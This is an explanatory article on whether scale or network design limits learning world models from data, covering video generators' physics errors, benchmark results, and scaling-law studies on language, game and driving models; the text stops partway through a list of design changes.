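# Is Scale or Architecture the Bottleneck for Learning World Models from Data?

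## What a world model is and what the two sides disagree about

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and predicts how that state changes, including in response to actions. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that psychologists were discussing such models in the 1940s and that control engineers have used equations of the same form since the 1950s. Large neural networks now learn from text and video, and their output often looks real but breaks simple physical regularities. For instance, a dropped ball can fall about as slowly as it would on the Moon. One side of a long-running dispute expects more data and computing power to remove such errors, while the other thinks the networks need a different design.

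The state of a thrown ball is its position and velocity. In each small interval, the ball moves by its average velocity times the length of the interval, while gravity adds 9.81 metres per second to its downward speed for every second of flight. If the ball is thrown horizontally at 10 metres per second from a height of 2 metres, then, ignoring air resistance, a tenth of a second later it is 1 metre further on, about 5 centimetres lower, and falling at roughly 1 metre per second. Applying the rule to those new numbers gives the ball's state after another tenth of a second. Feeding a model its own earlier predictions like this produces a long prediction, or rollout, in which small errors can accumulate. LeCun writes the general form as s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), where the next state depends on the current state s[t] and an action a[t], such as the swing of a bat.

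A single photograph of the ball shows where it is but not how fast or in which direction it is moving. Velocity is hidden state, a fact about the environment that affects what happens next but is missing from the current observation. A model has to recover it from earlier frames, so it needs some form of memory. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a typical system with four components: an encoder that compresses each observation, a recurrent state that carries information from earlier observations, a dynamics model that predicts the next compressed state, and a decoder that turns compressed states back into observations.

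### Prediction, representation and planning

Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a narrow use with a broad one. The narrow use, in reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and reward), refers to a learned transition rule plus a prediction of reward. The broad use covers any general-purpose simulator. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature into work that aims to understand the world's mechanisms and work that aims to forecast its future states. When comparing scale with architecture, it helps to distinguish three properties: accurate prediction, an internal representation of the true state, and usefulness as a simulator for planning.

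A model predicts accurately if the ball in its video lands where and when a real ball would. Accuracy is the easiest property to test, but it does not by itself show that the model has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe, though it seems unhelpful to credit the table with a model of the game. Video generators can also rely on the text prompt. An apple in a generated clip may fall because the network has captured the scene's dynamics or, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) warns, simply because the prompt called for it.

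Researchers usually test whether a network represents the true state with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity, such as force or height, from the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). If a simple probe can recover the ball's height and speed, the network represents that part of the state. Li and colleagues count the representation as learned only if an equally simple function could not recover the same quantity from the raw input. They also point to the practice of changing activations to check that the network uses what the probe finds. But they set actions aside, so a network could meet their criteria and still be unable to predict what happens when somebody catches the ball.

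In LeCun's scheme, an agent plans by proposing a sequence of actions, running the world model forward to predict the resulting states, and adding up a cost over those states. It revises the sequence to lower the cost, carries out the first action and starts again. A robot that catches balls therefore needs a model that correctly predicts the effects of its own arm movements, but the model doesn't have to draw the ball well. Zidan and colleagues report that MuZero, a DeepMind system, reached superhuman performance in several domains with a learned model that predicts only quantities relevant to planning. A badly drawn ball is therefore direct evidence that a network predicts inaccurately, but only indirect evidence about what the network represents or what an agent could do with it.

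### How the networks work

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to minimise a quantity called the training objective, such as the error in predicted pixels. Architecture, in the strict sense, means the network's input encoding, connections, memory and any other structure that its designers fix before training. Architecture and objective both contribute to inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of the data over others that fit equally well. For example, if every training clip shows a ball dropped from 2 metres, "all balls fall at the same rate" and "balls dropped from higher up fall more slowly" both fit the clips equally well, so only the learner's inductive bias favours one over the other.

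Most of the systems in dispute are transformers. A transformer processes tokens, which are small pieces of input encoded as lists of numbers, and computes each output by combining information from many tokens at once. In a large language model, the tokens are words or fragments of words. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's technical report on its video generator Sora, describes a way to make tokens from video. One network compresses the raw video in space and time. The system then cuts the compressed video into patches, each covering a bit of the picture over a bit of time, and uses these patches as tokens. A decoder turns the transformer's output back into pixels.

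In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, explains two common ways to generate from tokens. An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, each conditioned on all the previous ones. Engineers train a diffusion model by adding a large amount of noise to a video and having the network predict that noise. The model can then generate new video by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Sora is a diffusion transformer. Latent prediction differs from both methods because the model predicts a learned summary of future observations instead of their pixels. Its best-known form is LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

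Researchers test all these systems in three ways. Suppose the training videos show balls thrown at between 1 and 4 metres per second. An in-distribution test uses new clips from the same range. An out-of-distribution test uses conditions outside the training range, such as throws at 6 metres per second. A test of combinatorial generalisation uses new combinations of elements that each appeared separately in training. For example, the training set might contain large balls and bouncing balls, but no large ball that bounces. Almost everyone expects more clips from the same range to help with the in-distribution test, but the two sides disagree about the other two tests.

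### Two statements behind the dispute

Scale means the amount of training data, the number of parameters and the training compute. The best-known claim for scale is in the Sora report of February 2024, where OpenAI called scaling video generation models "a promising path" towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. Its samples improved markedly as training compute grew. OpenAI also listed abilities that nobody had built in: people and objects moved consistently through three-dimensional space as the camera turned, things often persisted after leaving the frame, and a man eating a burger could leave bite marks. It described these as "purely phenomena of scale", but acknowledged that Sora got the physics of shattering glass wrong and that food did not always change when someone ate it.

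That evidence is thinner than the claim. OpenAI judged the simulation abilities by looking at samples and withheld the details of the model, so outsiders cannot tell how much each ingredient contributed. One comparison in the report does not concern scale at all. A version of the model that the company trained on square-cropped videos sometimes left the subject partly out of view, and training on videos in their original proportions improved the framing. This was a fault in how engineers had prepared the data, and a change in the preparation repaired it. In OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) the company repeated the case for scaling with a new example: where earlier models might teleport a missed basketball into the hoop, Sora 2 let it rebound off the backboard. The announcement presents this as validation of further scaling, again without separating size from whatever else had changed. (OpenAI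 withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.)

LeCun's paper came out in June 2022, before Sora, and its main targets were language models and other large transformers. LeCun argued under the heading "Scaling is not enough" that current models have two limitations. First, they turn every input into tokens and generate it piece by piece, which suits text much better than continuous signals such as video. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) explains that a network can assign a probability to every word in a dictionary but not to every possible next frame, because nobody can list them all. Second, they reason only in a very limited way, because they have no internal variables with which to explore several interpretations of a scene or search for a good course of action.

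In 2022 LeCun called scale necessary but not sufficient, according to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*. In a later talk, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he criticized the hope of reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". He and OpenAI were also answering somewhat different questions. OpenAI wrote about simulators that render the world, while LeCun wanted a component for an agent that plans. A video model could therefore achieve much of what OpenAI hoped for without being the component LeCun wanted.

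The disagreement is also harder to follow because "architecture" and "scale" each refer to several things. LeCun objects to existing architectures' input encoding (tokens), their training objective (generating the input) and their lack of any search over actions. His own proposal adds a separate short-term memory, and the A in JEPA stands for "architecture", although much of what distinguishes the method is what it learns to predict. Other researchers who ask for a new architecture want physical laws or a simulator inside the network. These are separate changes, and an experiment on one provides little evidence about the others. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) separates some of them in a theoretical framework that relates success to how a bias towards simple explanations, the training task and the architecture interact. "Scale" can likewise mean training a model with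 ten times more parameters on the same clips, or training on ten times more clips.

### One slow ball and its possible causes

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) measured the Moon-like fall in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*. They gave six video generators a first frame showing a sports ball at a known height h between 0.5 and 4 metres, timed the fall in each clip, and computed the effective gravity as 2h/t². The average effective gravity ranged from 1.51 to 2.27 metres per second squared across the generators, compared with 9.81 on Earth. The 5-billion-parameter model Wan 5B averaged 1.81, at which a 2-metre drop takes about 1.5 seconds instead of 0.64.

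Almost any part of the system could have caused the slow fall in that clip. Slow-motion footage in the training data is an obvious candidate. Slowing a film by a factor of ten makes gravity look a hundred times weaker, because acceleration is distance divided by time squared. *The Pulse of Motion* (2026) blames the common practice of forcing videos with very different real-world speeds into standard frame rates, which leaves a model without a reliable time scale. Dropping frames and compressing the rest can also smooth away the ball's acceleration before the network receives the input. A model with poor memory could lose the ball's speed between frames. The objective may penalise a slow fall very little, because each frame still looks plausible. Nothing in the design forces the network to use one value of gravity throughout a scene. The network may also be too small, or its training too short.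 Thozhiyoor and colleagues list the data, the handling of time, the objective and a failure to learn continuous motion as likely contributors, but do not claim to have separated them.

Their experiments do narrow the possible explanations a little. If slow playback were the only problem, every object in a clip would fall too slowly by the same factor. For two balls dropped together from heights h₁ and h₂, the law h = ½gt² gives t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂, a ratio that doesn't depend on gravity, playback speed or the size of the scene. Most of the models also failed when tested against this ratio. With Google's Veo 3, the higher ball needed on average almost seven more frames than the lower one to cover the same distance, while with Wan 5B it needed about four fewer. Uniformly slow playback cannot produce these differences, though a model trained on footage at many speeds might conceivably mix those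 speeds within one scene.

Size did not help either. The 14-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Cosmos averaged 1.51, below the 1.85 of the 2-billion version, and the larger Wan model had a higher average than the smaller but a slightly lower median. This is suggestive at most, since models in a commercial family may differ in more than size. A small add-on did help. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained its roughly 80 million parameters on 100 rendered clips of single falling balls, and it raised Wan 5B's average from 1.81 to 6.43. It also cut the two-ball discrepancy from about four frames to one, although it had never been trained on two balls. They infer that the network already had the capacity but gave the wrong weight to what it had learned. That seems reasonable for this one fault, but the repair was partial, since individual drops still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64.

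### What each view predicts

If scale is the bottleneck, error on unseen conditions should keep falling as parameters, data and compute grow, with the design and the kind of data held fixed. For example, each increase should help a model predict more accurately where a ball will land when it is thrown faster than any in the training videos. Researchers summarise such trends in a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's error to its size, data or training compute. Rajasegaran (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Autoregressive Pre-training from Videos*, found that video models have scaling curves similar to those of language models, though with a different rate. Such curves give the scale view some support, but they are weak evidence unless they measure error on conditions outside the training range.

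If design is the bottleneck, the error curve for unseen conditions should flatten, and it should fall again only when someone changes the encoding, the memory, the objective or the built-in physics. The irreducible error of a fitted scaling law is the level it approaches but does not go below, and that level holds only for a given kind of data and a given design.

The error should also plateau if the videos are of the wrong kind. More slow-motion footage will not teach even a well-designed network how fast balls fall. On this third view, the error should drop when researchers keep the network and the amount of data the same but use different clips, such as ones with a known frame rate or ones that record which action caused which result. LeCun wrote that the quality of a world model will depend greatly on the diversity of the state sequences used to train it, and that much common-sense knowledge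 does not appear in any text. The data view is therefore compatible with his, and also with OpenAI's if a larger collection happens to include the missing footage.

That last possibility makes it hard to interpret successes from scaling. A bigger dataset usually covers more conditions, so a throw that was out-of-distribution for a small model may be in-distribution for a large one. In that case, the improvement comes from broader coverage rather than better modeling of motion. Plateaus are also hard to interpret, because an error that shrinks by a tenth for every tenfold increase in compute will look flat in any experiment that spans only a small range of sizes.

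## What large models still get wrong about physics

In 2026, several groups tested video models on a much wider range of experiments than falling balls. Any explanation based on scale, design or data has to account for their results. The broadest test includes melting ice, magnets and soap bubbles as well as mechanics, and the best model scores a little over half the available marks.

### Forty experiments with measurable answers

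*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu et al., October 2026) tested eight video models on the same 40 tasks. Each task consists of a starting picture and a prompt that describes how an experiment proceeds. Each model produced four clips per task, for a total of 1,280. The tasks test relationships that software can measure within a clip without knowing its true scale or frame rate, so scoring them doesn't require a film of the real experiment.

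In one task, a ball is launched at 45 degrees with speed v and lands at the same height. Its upward and forward speeds both start at v/√2. It stops rising after v/(√2g) seconds, at a height of H = v²/(4g), and takes equally long to fall, so it travels R = v²/g forward in total. The ratio H/R is therefore 1/4 for any v and g. This part of the test rules out clips in which the arc has the wrong shape, but not clips with Moon-like gravity.

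The software tracks the ball, measures the arc's height H and range R in pixels, and converts the error e = |H/R − 1/4| into a score of 1/(1 + e/0.1). For example, an arc with a ratio of 0.35 scores 0.5. A second score is based on whether the ball keeps a steady forward speed, gains downward speed evenly and follows a parabola. The physics score P is the average of the two scores, multiplied by 100.

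Some clips don't show the experiment properly, for instance because the ball vanishes halfway. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) therefore gives each clip a consistency score C, from 0 to 100, based on whether the required objects and events stay visible. The final score combines this with the physics score P. It is 0.15C + 0.85P if C is at least 80, and 0.15C otherwise. If P is 40, a clip with a C of 100 gets 49, while one with a C of 75 gets about 11. A low final score can mean either that the physics is wrong or that the clip doesn't show the experiment properly.

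ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. The other six models scored between 19 and 42. When the published task scores are averaged over all eight models, hydrostatics and buoyancy score highest, at about 68. Melting and freezing score lowest, at about 20, and motion and collisions second lowest, at about 28. The 45-degree throw averaged 18. Every free-fall clip passed the consistency check, but their average physics score was only about 14.

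No model earned any physics credit on the scenario in which a block of ice floats with a stone frozen inside it. While the ice floats, it and the stone push aside water that weighs as much as they do together. After the ice melts and the stone sinks, the stone pushes aside only its own volume of water, so the water level should drop.

The ranking of domains partly reflects how the tasks are scored. When liquid settles in a U-shaped tube, a difference of up to a tenth of the frame height between the two levels still earns at least 0.91, whereas an error of 0.1 in either free-fall measure earns 0.5. In a task about two blocks on a tilting board, blocks that never slide earn 0.7. The ranking therefore doesn't show that video models have learned fluids better than mechanics. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that some of the easier tasks end in a stable arrangement, while the hard ones require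 the model to get a sequence of events right.

They also tested the measurements themselves. On 480 simple animations with correct physics, the average physics score was 97.5, so the software rarely fails a correct clip, at least when the picture is clean. On generated clips, which are messier, the software agreed with a human rater about how to rank a pair 52% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 57% of the time. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

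### Pairs of objects in the same scene

In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) extended their two-ball drop test to eight phenomena, including friction, pendulums and springs. In the friction test, two blocks of different mass slide down opposite sides of a ramp and should arrive together. For most phenomena the score is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are two quantities that should be equal. This is fairly lenient, since a video in which one block takes twice as long as the other still scores 0.67. Even so, none of the six video generators averaged more than 0.42, although all scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality.

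The introduction to *Principia* states that a larger network does not improve physical consistency. The results are less clear-cut, as the scores for two model families show:

| Phenomenon | Cosmos 2.5, 2B | Cosmos 2.5, 14B | Wan 2.2, 5B | Wan 2.2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Bouncing | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Friction | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Rotational inertia | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
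| Projectiles | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Momentum | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Springs | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Pendulums | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The larger model scores higher overall in both families, and twice as high in the Wan family. On momentum, the larger model scores lower in both families, though the smaller model's score was already very low. In the 2025 two-ball tests, Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that the larger Wan and Cosmos models made the opposite error to the smaller ones. These results suggest that size helps with some regularities and not others, though two pairs of models are a small sample.

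### Resemblance to a filmed experiment

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, the best-known benchmark in this area. The researchers filmed 66 real experiments from three angles. A model receives the opening of a film and has to generate the next five seconds. Four measures compare its clip with the real continuation: where things move, where and when they move, how much they move, and how far the pixels differ. The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and a score of 100 means that the model's clips differ from the real ones no more than the two takes differ from each other.

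*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the Physics-IQ benchmark and found faults in more than half of its 198 test videos. Sixty-nine had unclear prompts. One prompt described a ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but did not indicate the ball's speed, so even a person could not have predicted the outcome. Fifty-nine videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. On the repaired benchmark, six models scored between 25 and 35, and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third.

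The revision does not address a more basic objection. Gao and colleagues point out that Physics-IQ scores how similar a generated video is to a reference video, not whether it obeys physical laws. A generated ball that bounces slightly to the left of the real one may lose marks without breaking any physical law.

Frame similarity can be a misleading measure of physical accuracy. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) compared clips from eight models with simulations in which the exact position of every object was known. Models with higher frame similarity had larger errors in the objects' three-dimensional paths, with a correlation of 0.89. Seedance 2.0 Fast had the most accurate paths and the least similar frames. Even its average path error was about twice the distance the objects should have moved, though some of that may come from the difficulty of estimating depth from video. Every model had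 its largest path errors in free fall, where an early mistake carries through the rest of the clip. This problem with frame similarity applies only partly to Physics-IQ, because three of its four measures are based on where motion occurs, not on the whole frame.

### The case for rapid progress

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) were much more optimistic about Google's Veo 3 in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. "Zero-shot" means performing a task from a prompt alone, without training for that task. The team, all at Google DeepMind, included three of the researchers behind Physics-IQ. They tried 62 tasks, generated twelve clips for each and judged the results themselves. A mirrored sphere reflected the room correctly in every clip, and a rock sank in water in 83% of clips. Objects fell correctly in half of the clips, both on Earth and on the Moon, and Veo 3 succeeded at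 a Bunsen burner task in a quarter.

Wiedemer and colleagues' strongest evidence of progress comes from seven further tasks that they scored systematically. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 2 solved 14% of the mazes, while Veo 3, which Google released within about half a year of Veo 2, solved 78%. They conclude that video models are on the way to becoming general-purpose vision systems. They also argue that the scores are a lower bound on what Veo can do, since the best prompt beat the worst by 64 percentage points in one symmetry task.

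None of those seven tasks measured physics, however. A person watching a clip can tell that a rock sinks, but would have trouble noticing that it accelerates at the wrong rate. This probably explains much of the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic results. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to answer questions about generated clips. Sora 2 scored 0.69 on physics and Veo 3 scored 0.68, well ahead of two open models, whose parameters anyone can download. When Thozhiyoor and colleagues measured the motion instead, newer closed models did no better than an open one: Veo 3.1 scored 0.38 and Google's Gemini Omni 0.41, against 0.42 for the larger Wan 2.2. The automatic judge is also less reliable on physics. According to Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered only 64.6% of the physics questions correctly on that dataset, compared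 with 88.4% of the questions about objects.

### Recognising whether a quantity has changed

A model that generates unrealistic physics might still recognise realistic physics. Benchmarks such as IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs test recognition with nearly identical clips. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a test from child psychology. Someone pours water into a glass of a different shape, or spreads out a row of coins, and the model has to say whether the amount is still the same. The amount stays the same in 192 videos and changes in 192 matched control videos.

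The 112 vision-language models scored between about 20% and 69%, compared with 33% for guessing and 98% for people. Models that did well when the amount stayed the same tended to do badly when it changed, which suggests that many are biased towards answering "the same". Tests with blank white images support this. On tasks where "the same" was correct, models gave that answer 86% of the time with blank images, but only about 60% of the time with the real frames. Luo and colleagues also counted how often a model got both videos of a matched pair right. Guessing would succeed on 11% of pairs, and 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%.

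Model size explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy on the conservation tasks (R² = 0.019), compared with about 24% on the controls (R² = 0.239), where larger models did better. This counts against the idea that conservation simply appears with scale, but less heavily than the 2% figure suggests. A small model that tends to answer "the same" already does well on the conservation tasks, which leaves a larger model less room to improve. Comparing model size with accuracy on matched pairs would be fairer. The models, which ranged from 1 to 76 billion parameters, also differed in their data and design, which could hide a real effect of size within any one family.

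Luo and colleagues blame the models' design. Most use encoders built for still images and combine information across frames only weakly. Giving them more frames did not reliably help. When one 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "the same", it put more weight on the first frame than when it answered correctly. Luo and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary.

Three newer systems, all from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision), got more than a third of the matched pairs right, so the "cannot" in the title is too strong for them. In *Principia*, vision-language models had to say whether a clip obeyed a physical law, and guessing would score about 50%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% on springs and 84% on friction but only 66% overall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55%. Thozhiyoor and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of architectural limits, but four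 models are weak evidence for that. Neither study tested the flagship language models of late 2026, so the best systems may now do better.

### Why comparing released models cannot settle the dispute

Size, training data and design may all have changed between Veo 2 and Veo 3, as with Sora 2, so the improvement is not clear evidence for scale. The developers of three of the six models in *Physics-IQ Verified*, including Sora 2, have not disclosed the number of parameters. Veo's results may also depend partly on a language model that its interface uses to rewrite prompts. Wiedemer and colleagues treated the two models as a single system, but they checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the starting image.

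A product can also change while keeping its name. Rädsch and colleagues ran Sora 2 on the original Physics-IQ in October 2025 and got 42.8, though from a single run. In April 2026 the same prompts gave 12.7. Better prompts raised the April score to 25.3, partly by stopping unwanted camera movement. Someone comparing Sora 2 with a rival could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the month and the wording of the prompts.

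Open models disclose more than closed ones, but their results are still hard to interpret. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, LingBot-Video, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, scored 32.3, and HunyuanVideo 1.5, with 8.3 billion, scored 32.0. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2 with further training, scored 96 on light reflection, where the original scored 0, but it scored 0 on a bouncing ball, where the original scored 86. Those zeros come from clips that failed the consistency check, so they reflect whether the experiment appeared on screen as much as whether its physics was right. Further training can also change a benchmark's rankings. *Physics-IQ Verified* lists Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano at 16 billion parameters, and *Physis-Lang* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned version of it beat Veo 3.1 on that benchmark.

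To separate the causes, researchers have to train the models themselves and change one factor at a time. They can do this with simulated mechanics, where they know exactly which speeds and collisions the training clips contained, but their models are much smaller than the commercial systems.

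## What scaling laws show, and how architecture changes them

By fitting a scaling law to a family of small models, researchers can predict the error of a model that would be too expensive to train just to find out. The usual formula is

L(C) = E + A·C^α

Here C is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. L(C) is the lowest error that any model size can reach with that much compute. E is the irreducible error, or floor. A sets how far the curve lies above the floor, and α, which is negative, sets how quickly the curve approaches it.

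More compute shrinks only the part of the error above the floor. If α is −0.1, ten times as much compute multiplies that part by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as much compute. If α is −0.2, halving it takes only 32 times as much. Taking logarithms of the law gives ln(L − E) = ln A + α ln C, a straight line with slope α.

### What a new design can change

A better design might lower A, make α more negative or lower E. Each change would have different implications for whether scale or architecture is the bottleneck.

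Lowering A is equivalent to having more compute. If α is −0.1, a design that cuts A by 10% does as well as the old design would with 2.9 times the compute. That could save a company a lot of money, but the design isn't really a bottleneck, because anyone willing to pay for the extra compute can get the same result from the old one.

A change in α matters more as models grow. Suppose two designs have the same error at 10²⁰ FLOPs and a floor of zero, but the first has an α of −0.1 and the second −0.15. The first then needs 100 times as much compute to match the error the second reaches at 10²⁴ FLOPs. A design with a better exponent can also do worse at small sizes and better at large ones, so comparing designs at one small size can be misleading. Researchers who build physical symmetries into networks hope to get a better exponent.

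If a new design achieves a loss below the old design's floor, no amount of compute will let the old design match it. This would be the strongest evidence for the view that design is the bottleneck, but some of the floor may instead come from real unpredictability, such as whether the driver ahead will turn left, or from too little distinct data.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a formula that separates the effect of limited data:

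L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the error of a model that has learned nothing, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training examples counting repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The three terms of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. Longer training doesn't change the overfitting term. With a fixed set of examples, the error therefore levels off above E, and larger models do worse beyond a certain size. For small networks trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters.

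Bryant and Liu tested the formula on runs with more compute or more distinct data than the runs they had fitted it to, and it beat the existing formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons. The fitted constants still depend on the training recipe, the design, and the kind of data.

### Evidence from language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made scaling laws widely known with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers, but their predictions stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' kept improving throughout the passage. This difference in memory mattered much more than a transformer's width or depth, which had little effect when the number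 of parameters was fixed.

Researchers have since revised some of Kaplan and colleagues' numbers. Kaplan's team advised using most extra compute to make models larger, but DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced most of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had counted parameters.

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google ran a broader comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). They trained more than 100 language models with ten architectures on the same text for the same number of steps. The table shows the loss (the error that training minimises) for four of the architectures. The ordinary transformer ranges from 16 million to 2.9 billion parameters.

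| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, is slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer at the smallest size and clearly behind it at the largest, even though its XL version uses more compute per step. Lightweight convolutions, which combine only nearby tokens, start close to the transformer but almost stop improving as they get larger. The Performer uses an approximation of the transformer's attention that takes less compute. Its loss fell by only 2.7% from the base to the large size, compared with 8.4% for the ordinary transformer.

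Of the ten architectures, the ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, though it often didn't have the lowest loss at a given amount of compute. This complicates the case for both scale and architecture, because architecture affected how much extra compute helped, but most of the cleverer designs lost their advantage as they grew. Researchers proposing a new architecture for world models should therefore show results at several sizes.

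Loss also predicted ability imperfectly. The XL version of the Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input during processing, had a loss of 1.61, the same as the large ordinary transformer. But it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while the ordinary transformer scored 78.3. A world model's loss can likewise be a poor measure of how accurately it tracks the state of a scene.

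These comparisons are limited because Tay and colleagues studied only text, did not tune the length of training to each size, and warn that they scaled up one of the ten architectures badly. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reported laws of the same form across several architectures and datasets, with exponents that depended on details of the training. If very different networks all follow power laws, finding one for a video model is weak evidence that its design is right, and the law's constants matter more.

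### World models of games and traffic

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) studied the question at Microsoft with 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game. They trained transformers to predict the next image, as a series of tokens, from past images and controller actions. The loss followed a power law. To test the fit, they trained a model of 894 million parameters with ten times more compute than any run used in the fit, and the best model size and amount of data were close to the predicted values.

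The exponents they emphasise describe how best to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data, which is a narrower question than how fast the error falls. With 256 tokens per image, the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.49, so ten times the compute called for a model about 3.1 times as large. With 540 tokens per image, the exponent was 0.62, so the model should be about 4.2 times as large.

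Changing the task made a bigger difference. When the same kind of transformer had to predict the player's next action from 540-token images, the exponent dropped to 0.32. Pearce and colleagues attribute this partly to the sparse training signal, since only 16 of the 556 tokens in each step were actions. Replacing the 540 tokens with a single summary of the image raised the exponent to 0.47 under the same fitting method. A different method gives 0.66 for the new encoding, but comparing that with 0.32 somewhat overstates the change.

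The input encoding therefore affects how best to scale a model, but these results don't show which encoding produces the better world model. Models that use 256 and 540 tokens per image predict different things, so their losses aren't comparable. The loss is also averaged over whole images, which are mostly scenery. Pearce and colleagues speculate that as the loss falls, a model learns shapes and colours first, then textures and physics, and then rare interactions between objects. If so, a small drop in loss late in training could matter more for physics than a large one early on.

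In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at the driverless-car company Waymo tested scaling on traffic prediction. They trained 84 transformers, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on roughly 500,000 hours of human driving. The models received the road layout, the traffic lights, and the positions, speeds and headings computed by the car's perception system, rather than video. They used these to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

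The team also had the models drive a car in simulated traffic, and counted a failure when the car caused a collision or got much further or much less far along its route than a human driver had. Failures fell steadily as training compute grew. This is some of the better evidence for scale, because the architecture stayed the same and the researchers measured driving as well as loss. It is weaker evidence about learning from video, where a network must infer hidden state such as velocity.

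The loss curve bent slightly, and adding a floor to the power law improved the fit considerably. Baniodeh and colleagues could not say what caused the floor. It might reflect the real unpredictability of drivers and pedestrians, which more scale would not reduce; limited and partly repeated data, which more data might fix; or information lost between the perception system and the network, which is a design fault. Their models also covered just over two orders of magnitude in compute, a short range for estimating a floor.

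### Ball positions in Rocket League

*MIRA* (2026) examines whether networks can recover positions from images, a question the Waymo team never had to ask. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues collected 10,000 hours of matches between bots in *Rocket League*, a video game in which cars knock a large ball around a walled pitch. They trained models of five sizes, from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, to generate the views of all four players from the players' actions. All five used the same data and recipe.

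A linear probe trained on each model's internal activations measured how well the model represented the ball's position. The probe's error fell from 2,130 game units for the smallest model to 1,448 for the largest. The pitch is about 10,000 units long, so even the largest model's probe was off by about a seventh of the pitch's length. A linear probe may miss information that the network holds in a more complicated form, so the ball's position in the generated output could be more accurate than the probe's error suggests.

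The probe's error fell by 32% while the number of parameters grew 50-fold. Hu and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, but if the trend were a power law with no floor, each tenfold increase in size would cut the error by about 20%. The gain may be smaller for larger models, since the biggest drop in error came between 100 and 300 million parameters, and the 2.5-billion and 5-billion models generated video of about the same quality.

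Changes of design had large effects at a fixed size. The team measured video quality with a statistical distance between generated and real clips, where lower is better. Its standard design, with 1 billion parameters, scored 163. Three changes made the result much worse:

- Training the image encoder from scratch, instead of using one already trained on other images, raised the distance to 375.
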